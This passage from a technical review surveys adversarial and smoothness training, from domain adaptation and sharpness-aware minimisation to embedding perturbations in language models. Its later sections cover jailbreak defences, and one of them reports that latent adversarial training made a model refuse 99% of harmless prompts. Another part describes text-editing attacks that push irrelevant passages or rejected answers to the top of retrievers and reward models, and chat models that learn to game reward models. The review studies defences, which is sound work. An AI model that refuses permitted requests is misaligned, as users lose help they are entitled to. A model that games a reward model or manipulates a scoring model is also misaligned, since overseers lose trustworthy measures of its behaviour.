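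DIRT-T's nearest competitor was a version of the Π model that, unlike DIRT-T, used augmentation. DIRT-T had higher accuracy on all the tasks they shared, but the Π model's figures came from another paper with different baselines. When moving from synthetic digits to house numbers, the Π model improved slightly more over its paper's source-only network (10.6 points) than DIRT-T did over its own (9.2 points).

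Shu and colleagues chose the weights of the loss terms using 1,000 labelled target images per task, although they searched only a few values. This would be impossible if the target had no labels. Those labels would also help considerably as training data. VAT had reached about 93% accuracy with 1,000 labelled house numbers for training, while adaptation from handwritten digits reached 76.5%. Adaptation from synthetic digits reached 96.2%, so adaptation is more attractive when the labelled source already resembles the target.

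The method also worked on Wi-Fi data, for which no standard augmentations exist. The task was to recognise people's movements from disturbances in the signal, with labels from one room and tests in another. Accuracy was 35.7% with source labels only, 38.0% with domain adversarial training and 53.0% with VADA. Shu and colleagues report no result here for VADA without the virtual adversarial loss, so part of the gain may come from the entropy term. DIRT-T did not improve accuracy further, apparently because VADA had already separated the target data into clear clusters.

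*A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes DIRT-T's improvement over VADA as slight, which fits the range of 0.4 to 4.9 points in the table. It also lists co-regularised alignment as a second method that uses the virtual adversarial loss, so more than one group was using the loss within the year.

### Phones, sensors and handwriting

The virtual adversarial penalty is still used for time series. *CPDA* (Ott and Mutschler, 2026) adapts classifiers between people, devices and recording conditions, using data such as readings from a phone's motion sensors. It matches the source and target data one class at a time, using labels to determine the classes in the source data and the network's own class probabilities in the target data. The penalty, applied to both datasets with a weight of 0.1, is meant to keep those probabilities stable.

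Their analysis limits the damage that wrong class probabilities can do. Let $q(x)$ be the network's class probabilities at a target input, $p(x)$ the true ones, and $M$ the largest possible loss. Replacing $p$ by $q$ changes the average target loss by at most

$$M\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\|q(x)-p(x)\|_1.$$

If the loss is at most 1 and the probabilities $q$ differ from the true ones $p$ by a total of 0.2 on average, the measured loss is off by no more than 0.2. This bound does not depend on smoothness, so the virtual adversarial loss helps only if it brings $q$ closer to $p$.

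Ott and Mutschler compared CPDA with 30 other methods on 13 datasets, using three network designs and repeating every transfer five times. One dataset, HHAR, records nine people's activities on many phones and watches. A convolutional network was 98.7% accurate when tested on the person it was trained on, but 63.9% accurate when tested on someone else. CPDA raised the accuracy on other people to 81.8%, closing about half of the gap. DIRT-T reached 80.1%, and CDAN, a form of domain adversarial training without the virtual adversarial loss, reached 79.9%. CPDA and DIRT-T, which both train for smoothness, were only slightly more accurate than CDAN, and they differ from it in several ways.

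On three representative datasets with three networks each, CPDA had the highest accuracy in five of nine cases. It did worse on one handwriting task, which involved recognising symbols written with a sensor pen and adapting from left-handed to right-handed writers. Its accuracy there was 78.1%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, while DDC, a 2014 method that matches features without a smoothness penalty, reached 84.3%.

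On WISDM, another set of phone recordings, DIRT-T seems to have neglected some of the less common activities. With the convolutional network, its accuracy was 61.3%, close to the 63.4% of ordinary domain adversarial training, but its macro-F1 score, which counts every class equally, was only 34.5%, compared with 45.2%. One possible explanation is the cluster assumption. When a small class lies close to a large one, the widest gap may be beyond both rather than between them, and a boundary pushed into that gap puts both in the same predicted class. CPDA, which includes a term that rewards variety in the predicted classes, had a macro-F1 score of 44.5%.

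Some of these comparisons are weak evidence about shifts. For PenDigits and Epilepsy, Ott and Mutschler created the source and target by randomly splitting one collection, which leaves little shift to adapt to. On uWave, a hand-gesture dataset, two of DIRT-T's results match those printed for other methods to the second decimal in both accuracy and F1, which suggests a copying error. Ott and Mutschler searched weights for the virtual adversarial loss from 0.01 to 0.25 but did not try zero, so the search cannot show how CPDA would perform without that loss.

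### Perturbing the weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation applies the worst-case idea to the network's weights. Its objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho} L(\theta+\delta),$$

where $L$ is the loss on a batch of examples and $\delta$ a change to all the weights. In practice, a single gradient step finds $\delta = \rho\,\nabla_\theta L/\|\nabla_\theta L\|_2$, and training then uses the gradient at the shifted weights. The aim is a flat minimum, around which small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss.

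In *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data*, Rangwani (2024) uses virtual adversarial perturbations of the inputs to help choose which target examples are most worth labelling. Another of his methods, smooth domain adversarial training, perturbs the weights to seek a smooth minimum, which he credits with making adaptation efficient and effective.

The flatness of a minimum and the smoothness of a classifier are different properties, even in a linear model. With weights $w = (3, 4)$, input $x = (0.2, 0.1)$ and no constant term, the score is 1. The worst input perturbation of length $\epsilon$ lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, while the worst weight perturbation of length $\rho$ lowers it by $\rho\|x\|_2$.

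| Weights | Score | Loss of score, inputs perturbed by 0.1 | Loss of score, weights perturbed by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.022 |
| (300, 400) | 100 | 50 | 0.022 |

Both versions have the same decision boundary, 0.2 from the input, so an input perturbation of 0.1 moves the score halfway to the boundary. A weight perturbation has almost no effect once the weights are large, so a minimum can look flat even when the boundary is close to the data. Unlike the virtual adversarial loss, flatness also depends on how the network is parameterized.

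Weight perturbations resemble a change of data source, such as a new sensor, in that they affect all inputs in a related way. The same $\delta$ applies to every example in the batch, whereas VAT and PGD choose a new perturbation for each input. In the first layer, changing the weight matrix $W$ by $\delta$ adds $\delta x$ to the signal from each input $x$. It is therefore plausible that flat minima help with such shifts, but there is no reason to expect a new sensor to produce the particular change that sharpness-aware training prepares for.

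### A source nobody has seen

Without target data, a developer cannot tell which regions the target distribution leaves empty, and so cannot deliberately place the decision boundary there. Maurya, Barik and Honorio (2022) argue in *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* that it makes sense to prepare for the worst case when nothing is known about the coming shift. They train on the worst perturbation of each example within a fixed radius and derive that perturbation exactly for several simple models.

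For linear regression, suppose that the prediction is wrong by an amount $e$. The adversary moves the input in whichever direction makes the error larger, and the worst squared error is

$$\big(|e| + \epsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2.$$

As before, $\|w\|_*$ is the L2 norm for an L2 limit and the L1 norm for an L-infinity limit. With $w = (3,4)$, $e = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the squared error rises from 1 to 2.25 under an L2 limit and to 2.89 under an L-infinity limit. Maurya and colleagues report better results than ordinary training on several real datasets, with little extra computation. The tasks include predicting responses to blog posts, classifying ImageNet pictures with linear models and filling in missing film ratings.

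They also claim an exact solution for networks with two layers. They write the loss as the difference of two convex functions and apply a standard algorithm for such problems. In general, that algorithm guarantees only a point where its updates stop making progress, and finding the exact worst case is NP-hard for networks of rectified linear units. The claim of exactness is therefore doubtful for the networks, although it is secure for the linear models.

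Many real shifts, such as a slight brightening of the whole image, lie far outside the set of perturbations allowed in training. Worst-case training can still help with them if it has made the network less sensitive in the direction of the shift.

### Noise, brightness and fog

For a linear model, we can work out which corruptions worst-case training should help against. Suppose training has made a model with weights $w$ classify an image correctly throughout an L2 radius of 0.5. Its score must then favour the correct class by more than $0.5\|w\|_2$. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel changes the score by a random amount with a standard deviation of $0.1\|w\|_2$, so changing the answer would take a deviation of five standard deviations, which happens less than once in a million draws. This is true even though the noise has a typical L2 length of 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image,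 the same as brightening every pixel by 0.1, because most of the noise lies in directions that do not affect the score.

A uniform brightness change, by contrast, adds $c$ to every pixel and changes the score by $c\sum_i w_i$. This has no effect if the weights sum to zero, but if they are all equal, it moves the score by $c\sqrt d\,\|w\|_2$. For a change of 0.1, that is $5.5\|w\|_2$, eleven times the margin that training secured. Worst-case training in a small ball discourages large weights but does not make them sum to zero. Instance normalisation removes the effect of uniform brightness, which may be why it helped so much with house numbers.

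Fog and low contrast pull every pixel towards the same value $g$. If a fraction $c$ of the original contrast remains, the score becomes

$$c\,w\cdot(x-g) + (w\cdot g+b).$$

The first part carries the information about the object and shrinks as contrast falls, while the second part stays the same for every image. In thick fog the second part determines the label, so all images get the same one. With a margin against small perturbations, this failure starts in thicker fog, but its cause remains.

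The *PRBench* results agree with the prediction for noise, although training directly on noise was often as good and much faster.

### When to expect a gain

Whether worst-case training helps on data from a new source depends on which features the training preserves and which ones the new source disrupts. Suppose a classifier sees two independent features. The first has an average value of $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1. The second has averages of $\pm0.2$ and noise of standard deviation 0.1, so it is more reliable despite its smaller signal.

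An adversary who can change each feature by $\epsilon$ can reduce each signal by that amount. If $\mu_j$ is the size of a feature's signal and $\sigma_j$ its noise, the best linear weights against this adversary are proportional to

$$\frac{\max(\mu_j-\epsilon,\,0)}{\sigma_j^2}.$$

A feature with a signal smaller than $\epsilon$ gets no weight. The table shows accuracy on the original source and on two new sources, each of which removes the signal from one feature and leaves the noise.

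| Training radius | Original source | Small signal erased | Large signal erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 67.3% | 96.3% |
| 0.1 | 98.4% | 74.8% | 93.1% |
| 0.3 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 50.0% |

Worst-case training helps if the new source erases the small signal, as blur might erase a fine texture, and the larger radius then helps more. The same training does harm if the source erases the large signal, which could be a background that happened to accompany one class in the training photographs and not part of the object. In that case, a radius of 0.3 leaves the classifier relying on the background alone. A radius of 0.1 does little harm if the large signal disappears and still helps somewhat if the small one does, so a small radius is safer when nobody knows what will change.

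Results on natural images suggest that the loss of useful features often outweighs the gain. Ordinary training did better than robust training on both the video frames that Taori and colleagues tested and the new photographs in CIFAR-10.1. New photographs of the same ten classes probably keep most of the small signals intact, so a network that has learned to ignore them loses accuracy in exchange for protection it does not need.

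Larger networks and pretraining could change the balance by supplying more features with large signals, but it would still depend on the kind of shift. Accuracy on the original source is not enough to choose the radius, because in the example it is always highest at a radius of zero, even when the small signal will disappear in the next source. To choose well, a developer needs at least some data from a source that differs from the original in the way the next one will.

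## Perturbing the internal vectors of language models, 2016 to 2026

Words are discrete, so a word cannot be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. The simplest numerical form of a word is a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that word's position and zeros elsewhere. Adding a small perturbation to this vector gives one that represents no word. Any two different one-hot vectors are also the same L2 distance apart, $\sqrt2$, so "good" is as far from "great" as it is from "bad". An L2 ball around a one-word text therefore contains no other word if its radius is less than $\sqrt2$, and the whole vocabulary if its radius is greater.

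### Moving the perturbation to embeddings

Language models convert each token (a word or part of a word) into an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed the embeddings instead of the words. They joined the embeddings of a text into one vector $s$. For adversarial training, they took one L2 step along the gradient of the loss with respect to $s$, and for VAT they used one power iteration. Because the radius limits the perturbation of the whole text, most of the perturbation can fall on a few important words.

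Embeddings are weights of the network, so training could make a perturbation of fixed length harmless by enlarging them, as Goodfellow and colleagues had found with unbounded hidden units. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues replaced each embedding $v_k$ with

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - m}{\sigma},$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate, with every word weighted by its frequency in the training texts. Normalisation alone did not improve accuracy.

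Normalisation also gives the perturbation radius a scale, because each normalised coordinate has a variance of 1 in running text. The average film review in IMDB, one of the datasets, has 239 words with 256 coordinates each, so its vector has a typical length of $\sqrt{61{,}184}$, or about 247. A radius of 5, which worked well, is about 2% of that. A single word's vector has a typical length of 16. If the vectors for "good" and "bad" both have this length, the angle between them in the baseline network puts them about 14 apart, so a perturbation of length 5 could not turn one into the other.

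### Results on reviews and news

The classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. Miyato and colleagues first trained it to predict the next word in the labelled and unlabelled texts. The baseline therefore already benefited from the unlabelled texts, and the table shows what adversarial training and VAT added.

| Training | IMDB film reviews | Elec product reviews | RCV1 news topics | Rotten Tomatoes |
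|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.39% | 6.24% | 7.40% | 17.9% |
| Adversarial | 6.21% | 5.61% | 7.12% | 16.8% |
| VAT | 5.91% | 5.54% | 7.05% | 19.1% |
| Both | 6.09% | 5.40% | 6.97% | 16.6% |

VAT had a lower error than adversarial training on the first three datasets, which had between about 15,000 and 25,000 labelled texts and more unlabelled ones, far from the setting of 100 labelled digits. On Rotten Tomatoes, VAT did worse than the baseline. Miyato and colleagues suggested that the penalty on unlabelled texts had overwhelmed the loss on the few, short labelled ones. A mismatch between the texts may also have contributed, since the unlabelled ones were Amazon reviews and the labelled ones were snippets from another collection. Oliver and colleagues later found that mismatched unlabelled images can do harm.

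Training with random noise on all the reviews gave an error of 6.78% on IMDB. This achieved 41% of VAT's improvement over the baseline, close to the 43% for fully labelled CIFAR-10. Random noise also left "bad" among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", because the two words fit the same grammatical positions. After VAT, "bad" fell to 21st place. Training on worst-case perturbations evidently taught the network a distinction that matters for judging reviews and that it hadn't learned from next-word prediction.

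Miyato and colleagues offered their method solely as a way to improve accuracy on ordinary text. They did not present it as a defence, because a perturbed embedding does not correspond to any word and an attacker who can only submit text has no access to the embeddings.

### FreeLB and SMART

By 2019, researchers usually started from a large pretrained model such as BERT or RoBERTa and fine-tuned it, meaning that they continued training on a labelled dataset for one task. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, added adversarial training to this stage. Their method starts from a random perturbation of the embeddings and takes $K$ steps of PGD. Each backward pass gives the gradient for the perturbation and, at almost no extra cost, the gradient for the weights. FreeLB averages the weight gradients from all $K$ passes and then updates the weights once:

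$$\text{training loss} = \frac1K\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} L(\theta, s+r_t, y).$$

The earlier "free" method for images updated the weights after every pass, so each perturbation was slightly out of date when training used it.

FreeLB averages the loss over the perturbations on its search path, from the random starting point $r_0$ through $r_{K-1}$. It omits the final perturbation, $r_K$, which is the worst it finds. With three steps, it therefore trains on one random perturbation and two partly optimised ones.

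Dropout complicated the search because it switched off different units at each step, so each step attacked a different network. Switching off the same units at every step raised the score on CoLA, which tests whether a model can judge if sentences are grammatical, from 69.3 to 71.1. The score is a correlation, with 100 for perfect agreement.

FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall test score on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, from 78.3 to 79.4 and RoBERTa-large's from 88.5 to 88.8. On the development set of CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, FreeLB scored 1.25 points higher than Zhu and colleagues' own RoBERTa run, but only 0.4 points higher than the published RoBERTa result. On the test set, the gain was 0.1 points.

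Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, used a smoothness penalty, which they traced to VAT. For classification, it is the worst-case change in the output, measured by the KL divergence in both directions:

$$\max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\Big[D\big(p(y|s)\,\|\,p(y|s+r)\big) + D\big(p(y|s+r)\,\|\,p(y|s)\big)\Big].$$

They applied it to the labelled examples of each task, with a radius of only $10^{-5}$ per coordinate and a single gradient step from a random start. Before projection, the step was up to 100 times as long as the radius, so any coordinate whose gradient was more than a few per cent of the largest ended at the limit. This made the search almost the same as a sign step.

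SMART also penalizes differences between the outputs of the current network and those of a running average of its earlier versions. Like the corresponding term in DIRT-T, this second penalty keeps the network from changing too much at once. Jiang and colleagues trained a BERT-base model with each penalty removed in turn. In the three tasks in the table, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE) or whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI).

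| Penalties | MNLI | RTE | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 63.5% | 91.1% |
| Output change between versions | 84.8% | 70.8% | 91.3% |
| Worst-case smoothness | 85.4% | 71.2% | 91.6% |
| Both | 85.6% | 71.2% | 91.7% |

Either penalty alone gave nearly all of the large gain on RTE, which has only 2,500 training examples. That gain probably came from restraining fine-tuning, and searching for the worst perturbation was one of several ways to do so. On MNLI, with 393,000 examples, the smoothness penalty mattered more. The full method gained 1.6 points on MNLI's development set of text genres absent from training, compared with 1.1 points on genres seen in training.

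When labels were scarce, training on related tasks first helped far more than training for smoothness. With 549 labelled examples from SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, BERT scored 52.5%. A version already trained on several language tasks scored 82.1%, and adding SMART raised this to 82.7%.

### Random noise at lower cost

Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, kept SMART's two-way divergence but dropped its search for the worst-case perturbation. Their method, R3F, applies random perturbation training to language models by adding Gaussian or uniform noise to the embeddings and penalising the resulting change in the output.

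The R3F paper compared the best of ten R3F runs with FreeLB's published scores, which were medians of five runs. Comparing medians for both methods is fairer. The table shows results for RoBERTa-large on the GLUE development sets. SST-2 is the task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

| Fine-tuning | MNLI | RTE | CoLA | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.2 | 86.6 | 66.2 | 96.4 |
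| Ordinary, longer and with a corrected optimiser | 90.8 | 87.4 | 68.4 | 96.9 |
| FreeLB | 90.6 | 88.1 | 71.1 | 96.8 |
| R3F | 91.1 | 88.4 | 70.6 | 96.2 |

R3F did better on two tasks and FreeLB on the other two. Careful ordinary fine-tuning slightly outscored FreeLB on MNLI and SST-2, so some of the gains credited to perturbations came from weak baselines. SMART's published scores on the four tasks were 91.1, 92.0, 70.6 and 96.9. Its lead on RTE is the main result that random noise did not match, although RTE scores vary by more than a point between runs.

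Aghajanyan and colleagues count the computation for one update as 3 units for ordinary training, 4 for R3F and 6 for SMART with a single search step, where a forward pass is one unit and a backward pass is two. Their counts for R3F and SMART seem too low, because both penalties compare two outputs, and backpropagating through both takes about twice as much computation as through one. Including this extra computation gives 6 units for R3F and 9 for SMART. Random noise still takes less computation than a search, and it made the penalty practical for generating text as well as classifying it. R3F raised a standard measure of summary quality from 24.2 to 30.3 on one dataset of Reddit posts.

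The theory of small perturbations may explain why the search added so little. With two classes, as in most GLUE tasks, the output is sensitive to small perturbations in only one direction. The penalties from random noise and from an L2 worst case then differ only by a constant factor, which a larger weight on the noise can cancel. A worst-case search should matter more with many classes, or with perturbations too large for the theory to hold. VAT beat random noise on IMDB, which also has two classes, but the radius was larger and the noise had no extra weight.

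For accuracy on ordinary text, the case for searching for the worst-case perturbation is weak when the model is pretrained and the perturbation is tiny. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) adds a small piece of supporting evidence. This entry in a competition on judging an argument's logic separately from its content tried FreeLB alongside other penalties. The version with FreeLB scored 57.53, the same as a version with a KL penalty that takes less compute, and the team dropped FreeLB when they moved to a larger model. The two versions differed in more than the search, so the comparison does not isolate its effect.

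### Training models to keep refusing

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests, but some prompts, called jailbreaks, still obtain harmful answers. Generating jailbreaks for training is slow because it requires searching through discrete text. Continuous adversarial training, described in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux and colleagues, 2024), replaces this search with a few gradient steps that perturb the token embeddings. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) reports that this method often improved robustness to several families of attack but reduced ordinary performance.

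Latent adversarial training (LAT), which Casper and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues developed, perturbs the activations inside the model. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, describe the model as two parts. The first, $f$, turns a prompt $x$ into activations, and the second, $h$, turns the activations into probabilities for the response. In the targeted version, the search looks for the perturbation that makes an unwanted response most likely:

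$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon} L\big(h(f(x)+\delta),\, y_{\text{bad}}\big).$$

Training then lowers $L\big(h(f(x)+\delta^*),\, y_{\text{good}}\big)$, so that the model gives the wanted response, usually a refusal, despite the perturbation. An untargeted search only raises the loss on the wanted response, so it could find a perturbation that produces meaningless text instead of a harmful answer. The targeted search looks for perturbations that produce the behaviour training is meant to prevent.

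Merzouk and colleagues applied targeted LAT to Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, using 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, none of which mentions harmful requests. They trained the model to disagree with statements such as "I insult people" while perturbations pushed it towards agreeing. They perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with an L2 radius of 6. Each round had 16 PGD steps followed by 4 weight updates. They froze the original weights and trained only a small set of added ones. Training took minutes on a single GPU.

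Merzouk and colleagues used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, to compare this variant with standard LAT, which trains on thousands of harmful prompts. On Qwen3-8B, the variant reduced the success rates of direct requests and five jailbreak methods to nearly zero, as low as standard LAT or lower. The model's scores for knowledge, arithmetic and truthfulness stayed close to the original model's. However, they chose to stop training at the point where the model was most robust without a significant drop in these scores, and further training reduced them. The model trained with standard LAT needed additional training on harmless data to recover its abilities. On Llama-3-8B, standard LAT resisted some of the attacks slightly better than the variant.

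### The cost in harmless refusals

A model that refuses every request never complies with a harmful one, and tests of knowledge or arithmetic may not reveal that it refuses too much. Merzouk and colleagues therefore also used about 1,000 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The original Qwen3-8B refused 53% of them. Standard LAT raised this to 99%, while their variant raised it only to 66%. Much of standard LAT's success on HarmBench may therefore come from refusing anything that resembles a harmful request.

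*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) also used LAT as a baseline. The paper's method adjusts a few of the model's internal features while it is running and does not retrain it. Both methods were tested on four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, against 13 attacks. LAT reached higher peak safety on three models. On the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods were about equally safe, but LAT harmed ordinary ability markedly more.

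This comparison gives LAT some advantage, because LAT trained on about twice as much data. It also omits an important drawback, the refusal of harmless requests, because Assogba and colleagues measured ability by knowledge, instruction following and the fluency of responses to harmful requests. The strength of their method is adjustable after training, whereas a model trained with LAT has one fixed balance between safety and ability.

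### Whether the protection reaches real text

Zhu and colleagues argued that an adversary who perturbs embeddings is strictly stronger than one who edits text, because it can make changes that no text can produce. This holds only if the perturbation radius is large enough to include the text edits too. In the IMDB example, replacing "good" with "bad" takes a perturbation nearly three times as long as the radius. Inserting a sentence changes the number of tokens, so no perturbation of the original embeddings can reproduce it, whatever the radius. *TAVAT* (2020) treats training on embeddings as suitable for tasks that do not need adversarial examples made of real words.

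Zhu and colleagues tested FreeLB's robustness only to perturbed embeddings, not to edited text. They ran 2,000 steps of PGD around development examples that all the models classified correctly. On the grammar task, the median of the largest increase in loss was 0.0006 with ordinary fine-tuning, 0.00014 with FreeLB, and 0.013 with plain PGD training. The search was thorough, and 100 different starting points led to almost the same loss. But the radii were so small that even the ordinary model's increase was far too small to change a typical prediction.

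Jiang and colleagues tested SMART on real text from ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to mislead earlier models. With the same combined training data, SMART raised RoBERTa-large's test accuracy from 53.7% to 57.1%. Most of the gain came from the third and final round, where accuracy rose from 44.4% to 50.3%, while accuracy on the first round fell slightly. Because nobody wrote these examples against the SMART model itself, they test how well it handles difficult language more than how well it resists an attacker.

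Tamber and colleagues made the most direct measurement. They studied three kinds of model that score text: retrievers, which find passages relevant to a query; rerankers, which put those passages in order; and reward models, which rate a chat model's answers. Success is clearly defined for attacks on these models: an edit succeeds if it moves an irrelevant passage to first place or gives a rejected answer a higher score than the preferred one. Scoring models also can't lower an attacker's success rate by refusing more often, as chat models can.

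They trained each model against perturbations of its token embeddings, computed with a single PGD step under an L2 limit, then attacked it with three kinds of text edit. Each attack ran for up to 512 rounds and tried up to 256 candidate texts per round. The table gives the average number of rounds, counting failed attacks as 512, and the share of inserted sentences that raised a text's score.

| Model and training | Spelling and word errors | Token swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentences | Ordinary score |
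|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever, ordinary | 63 | 16 | 34 | 31.2% | 57.0 |
| Retriever, PGD | 80 | 17 | 36 | 28.2% | 58.1 |
| Reranker, ordinary | 122 | 62 | 88 | 21.1% | 61.5 |
| Reranker, PGD | 168 | 76 | 91 | 20.1% | 62.2 |
| Reward model, ordinary | 98 | 94 | 49 | 2.3% | 63.3 |
| Reward model, PGD | 148 | 123 | 66 | 2.0% | 63.3 |

Robustness to continuous perturbations carries over only partly to edited text. An attacker needed about 30% to 50% more rounds to succeed against the reward model, but only 7% more to succeed against the retriever with either kind of swap. Given the full 512 rounds, the text edits still succeeded at least 89% of the time against every PGD-trained model. Protection against inserted text was slight and unreliable. When Tamber and colleagues increased the training radius, the reward model became no more robust to inserted sentences, and the reranker tended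 to become more vulnerable to another kind of insertion.

The number of rounds strongly affects these conclusions. Tamber and colleagues found that allowing fewer rounds made the models look more robust than they were. The near-zero rates on HarmBench therefore call for caution, since they show only that particular attacks failed within particular limits on effort, even though two of the five jailbreak methods there adapted to the defended model. The large difference between the two sets of results may also reflect LAT's longer search (16 steps instead of one) and the option of refusing.

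Training directly on edited and inserted text protected the scoring models better, and combining it with PGD generally gave the strongest results. For the reward model, the combination raised the average number of rounds to 276, 272 and 83 for the three kinds of edit, and cut the success rate of inserted sentences to 0.03%. The model's ordinary score fell slightly, from 63.3 to 62.9. Tamber and colleagues also describe *MixAT* (2025), which combines paraphrased harmful prompts with continuous perturbations for chat models. The two kinds of training complemented each other there too, but often reduced ordinary performance.

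A more robust reward model can also improve the chat model that learns from it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a chat model trains to raise its score from a reward model, and it may learn to give poor answers that score well. Tamber and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with an ordinary reward model and with one that had received the combined training. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the answers of the chat model trained with the robust reward model 46.3% of the time and those of the other chat model 42.6%, with the rest tied. With a stronger penalty on drifting from the original model, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. The chat model also drifted less when it trained with the robust reward model. Tamber and colleagues did not run this experiment with PGD training alone, so it is unknown how much of the improvement came from continuous perturbations.
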